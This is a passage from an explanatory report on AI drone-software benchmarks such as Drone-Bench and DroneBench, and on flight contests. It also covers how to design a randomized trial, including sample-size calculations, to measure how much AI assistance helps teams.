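Andon Labs also ran Fable 5's software on the real drone. The software detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline software. But it could not get from one room to another, and once flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Fable 5 reached the baseline for navigation in the simulator, but on the real drone, errors in its reconstruction of the office also affected localisation and navigation. A program can therefore pass a sub-task in isolation but fail it when the input comes from an earlier sub-task.

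Small failure rates add up in such a chain. If each of five steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An assessor who saw five scores of 90% might therefore overestimate the drone's reliability.

But the same arithmetic shows why sub-task scores can give an early warning. Suppose four steps each work 95% of the time and the fifth never does. The score for the whole task would be zero, the same as for a model that could do nothing. If a new model raised the fifth step to 95%, the whole-task score would jump to 77%. Sub-task scores would have shown in advance that only one step was missing, although not how long it would take to fix.

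OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 21 September it had beaten the Drone-Bench baseline on all five sub-tasks, according to Bloj (2026) in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*. Anthropic had described reconstruction as the missing piece when it published Fable 5's results that summer, but that description was out of date within about three months.

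Beating the baseline on five simulated sub-tasks is strong evidence that Astra can write each part of the software, but it does not by itself show that the parts would work together on a real drone. If Astra's result was the best of several runs, its average result could be lower.

### Does the task really need all five steps?

Anthropic describes the five sub-tasks as necessary for the overall task, but a commenter in the discussion of Drone-Bench questioned this. The commenter pointed out that a person who walks into a room to find someone starts moving and builds up a picture along the way, without mapping the whole place first. Andon Labs replied that step-by-step commands had worked badly. This only partly answers the objection, because a program could also explore and map at the same time.

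Such a program, if a model wrote one, might find and follow the person but score badly on reconstruction, so sub-task scores would understate what the model could do. Also testing the whole task would reveal this, so the real flights are useful even though there were few of them.

The advice against step-by-step control may also be becoming outdated. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra can specify a robot's exact movements itself and briefly led a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of specialised systems. But it paused for seconds before each movement. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres in a three-second pause, so direct control would still be too slow for following people.

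### A baseline set by people working with AI

For the baseline, Andon Labs' staff wrote a program for each sub-task with the help of coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code. They then showed that the programs worked together on the real drone. Anthropic says the baseline represents what AI experts who are not full-time roboticists can achieve with modern tools. It argues that testing people without AI would no longer reflect how software is written.

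The score of a small team using AI is a sensible baseline for deciding when a model can replace such a team, but a poor one for measuring uplift, because it already includes some. Suppose people score 40 points without AI and 70 with the coding agents available when the benchmark was made. A newer model scores 75 alone, and people who use it score 90. The model would pass the benchmark, with 75 points against 70. The uplift from the new model would be 50 points (90 − 40), but the benchmark would include neither of those two scores.

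The baseline also becomes outdated as AI improves. If Andon Labs' staff repeated their work with Fable 5 or Astra, they would probably write better programs, which would raise the baseline. Keeping the old baseline allows comparisons between models over time, but "better than people working with AI" then means people working with the AI of early to mid-2026 at the latest.

### DroneBench, a test of control engineering

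Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer, built a separate test called DroneBench in 2026. It covers four problems in simulation, with no course or real drone: controlling an unknown system, estimating a drone's position and speed, flying it to a target, and training a vision model to follow arrows in images.

Each problem has numerical pass criteria. In the estimation problem, for example, the typical error must stay below 1 metre for position and 0.5 metres per second for speed. In the flight problem, the drone must finish within 10 centimetres of each target. For full credit, the software must also cope with a 10% change in the drone's mass or motor strength. Models may test and resubmit their programs, but they cannot see the exact scoring code.

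Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 60% of attempts overall, roughly three times the rate of the Claude models from three months earlier. Holder solved all four problems himself, mostly in an hour or two each. His results provide a human baseline from someone who wrote the software, but they come from only one person, an expert who had designed the problems.

DroneBench can show more precisely than Drone-Bench which part of the engineering a model gets wrong, but it leaves out most of what made the flight contests hard, such as poor lighting, damaged camera images and the need to make every part work on one small computer.

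### What contests and model tests each do better

The table compares the model tests with three of the flight programs.

| Test | Layout | Real flights | Who scored it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA, Phase 1 | Changed between runs in the first experiment | 812 runs | Testers from outside the teams | A pilot flew the drone; results unpublished |
| Swift | One known track | 25 races | Swift's developers | Three champions flew |
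| A2RL, April 2025 | One known track | All scored runs | The organisers | Champions flew |
| Project Fetch | One warehouse | None; robot dogs | Anthropic | Four people wrote software without Claude |
| Drone-Bench | One office | A few demonstrations | Andon Labs | Andon Labs' staff wrote software with coding agents |
| DroneBench (Holder) | No course | None | Holder's scoring code | Holder wrote his own solutions |

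The flight contests are much better evidence about real drones because they exposed software to bent cables, blown debris and show lighting, which nobody had put in a simulator. Drone-Bench's real flights revealed the doorway error, but they were all in one office at low speed. Anthropic acknowledges that the benchmark used a single floor plan and few people, with no tests outdoors or in large crowds.

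Neither approach includes enough testing on unseen courses. A2RL's teams practised on the final track, and Drone-Bench uses the same office for every model. Anthropic did not have access to Drone-Bench, so it could not train Fable 5 on that office, but a program that works there may still fail in a different office.

A test without flying could cover a wider variety of buildings fairly easily. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs test, in which an AI agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Scores run from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect plan. The agent keeps a notepad from one apartment to the next, so the 50 results are not fully independent, but they are still better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar buildings than 50 attempts at one office would be.

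Model tests are also far easier to repeat. If Andon Labs ran all 15 models ten times on all five sub-tasks, that would be 750 runs, almost as many as FLA's 812, which took four field experiments over 13 months. Every model also had the same tasks and baseline, so Drone-Bench has the fixed reference that FLA and OFFSET lacked.

Drone-Bench is closer to A2RL than to Swift's races in how independently it was scored. Andon Labs ran the test and included models from three developers, although it consulted Anthropic on the design and wrote the baseline itself. In Project Fetch, Anthropic chose the tasks, supplied the participants, decided when to give a hint and measured the uplift from its own model.

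Project Fetch nevertheless has the most important baseline for measuring uplift, a comparison group that wrote software for the same robot on the same day without the model. The champions in the drone contests only flew drones and did not write software for them.

### Results that go out of date within months

Many flight contests take longer to organise than AI models now take to improve substantially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. It has measured doubling times of several months. If the length doubled every four months, for example, the growth over a longer period would be

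growth factor = 2^(months ÷ 4)

A2RL's first two championships were nine months apart, long enough for a 4.8-fold increase. Even the two months between the AI Grand Prix's September qualifier and its planned November final would allow an increase of about 1.4-fold.

These factors suggest how much the help available to a team could change between entering a contest and flying in it. If one team kept the model it had at the start of the season and another switched to a new one halfway through, their results would reflect different kinds of assistance. The factors are not forecasts for drones, because METR's tasks are mostly software. A model that can work on a program for five times as long won't make a drone five times faster or more reliable.

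Publication adds delay. MAVLab beat the three champions in April 2025, and the journal paper appeared 18 months later, in October 2026, when DeGeurin reported the win. With a doubling every four months, that delay would mean a factor of about 23. The paper is still good evidence about MAVLab's drone, because that software has not changed since the race. An uplift figure from April 2025 would be much more outdated, because it would describe a model few people would still choose.

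Simulated tests can keep up with new models more easily than trials with people can. Andon Labs needs no hall, pilots or spare drones to test a model in its simulator, and the result for Astra appeared less than three weeks after the model's release. Project Fetch took a day to run, but Anthropic published the results three months later, and seven months after that its newer model was completing four of the tasks alone in under ten minutes.

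## Could a contest show how much AI assistance contributed?

Unlike Drone-Bench, a contest has a large number of people writing flight software. Some of them may already use AI, which the AI Grand Prix explicitly allows. To measure uplift, the organisers would have to assign AI use to teams at random, rather than compare teams that chose to use it with teams that didn't.

### Why a leaderboard can't separate AI from skill

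A team's rank reflects its tools, skill, hours, money and luck. The AI Grand Prix requires no professional credentials and accepts individuals and teams of up to eight. The Czech team that reached the final consisted of two company founders and the sixteen-year-old son of one of them, according to Brejlová, and it competed against university teams. The rules also gave teams sponsored by the contest's partners automatic entry to the California round, so a place there did not always depend on a score.

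Suppose 100 teams enter a race, half of them use AI, and AI makes no difference to any team's chance of finishing.

| | Used AI | Finished | Did not use AI | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineers | 40 teams | 24 (60%) | 10 teams | 6 (60%) |
| Beginners | 10 teams | 2 (20%) | 40 teams | 8 (20%) |
| All teams | 50 teams | 26 (52%) | 50 teams | 14 (28%) |

The uplift from AI is zero, and the AI users lead by 24 percentage points only because 80% of them are experienced engineers, compared with 20% of the other teams.

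An analyst who knew each team's experience could compare teams with similar experience and find that the effect of AI was zero. In a real contest, the teams also differ in motivation, free time and access to a test hall, and nobody records most of this. The error can also go in the other direction, because a helpful model will look harmful if teams turn to AI mainly when they are stuck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the selection bias from voluntary AI use as severe.

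### The AI Grand Prix's disclosure rule

The contest's official rules require teams to tell the organisers in writing about any generative AI tools they used to develop their software, and to confirm that this use did not violate anyone's licence terms. The same paragraph requires teams to disclose open-source software, so its main purpose is probably to settle who owns the code.

The rule does not require teams to say which model they used, for which parts of the software or for how long. A team that asked a chatbot to explain one error message and a team whose code came entirely from an AI agent could submit the same sentence. COMAP (2025), which runs mathematical modelling contests, has a broader policy that requires teams to be open about all their uses of AI, including the autocomplete tools built into code editors.

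The disclosures could still show what share of teams used AI, and whether that share was higher among the 15 teams in California than among all 3,000. If teams volunteered more detail, an analyst might learn whether they used AI more for perception than for control. But the disclosures can't show how a team would have done without AI. If nearly every team used it, there would be few teams without it for comparison.

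More detailed records would not solve this. In a biology trial that logged every participant's AI use, heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at the one task where researchers checked for a link. Asking teams how much AI helped them is not a good substitute either, since METR (2026) warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

As of early December 2026, neither Anduril nor the teams appear to have published any of the disclosures. The rules don't require publication, and they forbid participants from releasing information about the contest without Anduril's written approval. The organisers may use the teams' code only to run and judge the contest, and only until the 2026 season closes. The teams still own the code, so a researcher who wanted to study it later would have to ask them.

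### Turning the contest into an experiment

The biology trial is a useful model for a fairer design. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. The participants spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks without human help.

A flight contest could start by testing every team's programming skill and familiarity with AI. The organisers would then pair teams with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the AI model. This makes it unlikely that most of the strong engineers end up in the same group. The coin toss has to assign whole teams, because members share code and one person's AI access would help the whole team.

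Both groups would receive the same standard drone, manuals, working hours and test flights. Equal information matters because a model may help mainly by replacing a missing manual, as it partly did in Project Fetch. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on using AI before randomly assigning them to groups, so both groups had the training but only one had access to AI.

The organisers should also keep the same model version throughout, unlike the biology trial, which gave its AI group GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

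At the end of the working period, each team would hand in a final program. The organisers would set out a course that no team had seen and fly every program the same number of times. They would vary the gate positions between flights but use the same layouts for both groups. They would also mix the order of the teams and rotate the drones, so that neither group got all the morning light or the better sensors.

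Every team has to fly, even the weakest, which is very different from how contests normally work. If a qualifier removed the weakest teams first, a helpful model could look harmful, just as it could if average speeds left out failures. For the same reason, teams that drop out should count as failures in their original group.

The people who score the flights should not know which teams had AI assistance. In the biology trial, participants submitted samples under random codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. A contest could give each program a code name and use sensors on the gates to record the result. The safety pilots should not know either. A pilot who expects the AI-assisted programs to fly well might wait longer before taking over, which would give those programs more chances to recover.

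### Would enough people agree to work without AI?

METR has had trouble with this in software research. In an experiment that began in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers submitted tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Other developers declined to take part.

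These choices probably lowered the measured benefit. Developers from METR's earlier study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger, because the missing tasks and people were those expected to benefit most from AI.

A contest would avoid part of the problem because the organisers choose the task, so nobody can hold back the parts that suit AI. METR's options for a better study include fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. METR also considers assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study, but warns that this could make more people refuse to join.

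The timing of a refusal also matters. If every team must agree before the draw to accept either assignment, those that refuse never enter, and the two groups remain comparable. The result then applies only to people willing to work without AI, who may be a shrinking and unusual group. If teams leave after learning that they won't get AI, the groups are no longer comparable. The organisers could discourage teams from leaving by offering separate prizes for each group and giving everyone AI access in a later, unscored round.

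If too few teams are willing, the organisers could compare a new model with the AI tools people already use. This would be easier to recruit for and closer to how people now work. But it would measure only how much the new model adds to the old tools, which could be close to zero even if both are far better than no AI.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

Participants assigned to work without AI could still use it at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns about this "after hours" use. It also notes that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so participants may get AI help without looking for it.

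Even modest cheating can make a large effect harder to detect. Suppose 16% of flights succeed without AI and 32% with it. If a quarter of the teams in the comparison group secretly use AI and benefit fully, that group's success rate rises to 20%, and the measured uplift falls from 16 points to 12. The organisers would then need nearly twice as many flights to detect it.

The best answer is to have everyone work on site. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers have to observe participants directly anyway, for safety and to collect data. Hong and colleagues issued laptops, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. They also blocked email and messaging. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people without AI admitted using it occasionally to help them study. Excluding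 those 4 did not change any of the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

A supervised contest is realistic, since the AI Grand Prix planned its California round as a two-week in-person event. The organisers would also have to disable AI autocomplete in code editors and check laptops for models that run offline. If they catch a team cheating, the main analysis should still count that team in its original group. Teams that cheat may be the most desperate or the most ambitious, so removing them would undo some of the balance the draw created.

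### Contest entrants are not novices

Drone contests attract university laboratories and companies, but someone assessing an AI model may want to know how much it helps beginners. Uplift measured in these teams could be too low an estimate for beginners if the teams already know what they could learn from the model, or too high if only experts can spot the model's mistakes and make good use of the rest.

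The organisers could recruit beginners directly instead of waiting for them to register. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston and accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Even so, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most such studies will rely on students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI. A result for engineering students learning to program drones would therefore not necessarily apply to people with no technical education.

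A contest could include both beginners and experts, but *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether two kinds of people benefit differently takes about four times as many participants as measuring the average effect. With only a few dozen teams, organizers would do better to choose one population and name it when they report the result.

### How many teams would it take?

In FLA's last comparative experiment, 16% of runs reached the goal. Suppose that is the success rate without AI, and the organisers want to detect a doubling to 32%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. If all flights were independent, the number needed in each group would be

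n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ (0.32 − 0.16)² ≈ 108

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance at the two success rates. The last part is the square of the difference between those rates, so detecting a small difference takes far more flights. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) uses the same formula to show that detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes 385 people per group.

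But flights by one team are not independent, because they use the same program. If it can't recognise a gate in dim light, it may fail on flight after flight. Statisticians describe how alike a team's flights are with a correlation between 0 and 1. At 0, two flights by one team are no more alike than flights by different teams, and at 1, all of a team's flights end the same way.

The correlation here is assumed to be 0.2. With an average success rate of 16%, that would mean the teams' true success rates typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points. FLA's published totals can't provide a better estimate of the correlation because they combine the three teams. Hemming and colleagues give 0 to 0.1 as the common range in medicine, but repeated flights of one program are probably more alike than patients at the same clinic.

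If each team flies 20 times, the number of flights has to increase by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The organisers therefore need 108 × 4.8, or about 518, flights per group. At 20 flights per team, that requires 26 teams in each group and 52 altogether. Twenty flights by one team provide about as much information as one flight by each of four different teams.

More flights per team help less and less.

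| Flights per team | Teams needed per group | Flights per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 39 | 195 |
| 10 | 31 | 310 |
| 20 | 26 | 520 |
| 100 | 23 | 2,300 |
| No limit | 22 | – |

The minimum is the number of independent flights multiplied by the correlation:

108 × 0.2 = 21.6

That rounds up to 22 teams per group. With fewer, no number of extra flights would give the organisers an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Unlimited flights would let them measure exactly how good each team's program was, but with so few teams, one group might still have drawn the better engineers.

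Hemming and colleagues describe a real case in which the feasibility of a trial depended on the correlation. Health researchers in England wanted to test whether support workers could raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, and had 20 midwifery teams for each group. Earlier trials suggested a correlation between 0.005 and 0.07. At the low end, 22 women per team would have been enough. At the high end, the researchers would have needed at least 27 teams per group, so 20 would have been too few however many women each team included.

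The flight example is just as sensitive to the correlation. With 20 flights per team, a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the number of teams needed per group to 16, while 0.4 would raise it to 47. Testing skill before the draw can reduce the number here too. If the test scores explained half of the differences between teams, and the analysis accounted for this, each group would need roughly 16 teams instead of 26.

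Existing contests are too small to show how much AI assistance contributed. The full experiment would take 52 teams and 1,040 flights, but only 15 teams reached the AI Grand Prix's physical qualifier. A contest with 15 teams split into two groups, each team flying 20 times, could reliably detect only a rise from 16% to nearly 50%. Under the stricter threshold in *Principles and Guidelines*, a p-value below 0.005, detecting a doubling would take 44 teams per group instead of 26.

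### What a trial with 153 novices could detect

The biology trial had no clustering problem, because each participant worked alone and counted as a separate result. A contest with 52 teams of three would need 156 people, almost the same number as the trial. If they entered alone and flew five times each, the organisers could detect a smaller rise, from 16% to about 27%, with fewer flights. This assumes the same correlation, and that people working alone would succeed as often as teams, which they might not.

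Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a large effect. They expected 18.8% of participants without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete three core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only 5 of 76 people without AI (6.6%) and 4 of 77 with it (5.2%) completed the tasks.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial therefore ruled out an uplift close to the 22 points the researchers had planned for, at least for those participants, tasks and models. It did not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because at such a low rate a doubling adds fewer than seven points. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise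 to about 17%). An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would have required around 400 people per group.

The researchers had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but the tasks were still much harder for novices than expected. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both figures were too high.

A flight contest could easily make the same mistake, since FLA's 16% came from professional research teams. If novices succeeded on only 5% of flights without AI, detecting a doubling to 10% would take 104 teams per group instead of 26. The organisers would need to test the course on a fair number of novices before setting its difficulty and the number of teams.

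The biology trial did find signs of a smaller benefit on easier tasks and intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The difference was just short of the trial's threshold for significance (p = 0.059), but participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that made up four of the tasks.

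A flight contest could measure similar partial progress by counting the gates passed. The organisers would have to choose that measure before the trial, because if they could pick from enough measures afterwards, at least one would be likely to favour AI by chance. Hong and colleagues planned to compare overall success and a few milestones, but added the finer division into steps when so few participants finished. The results from that division are therefore weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.
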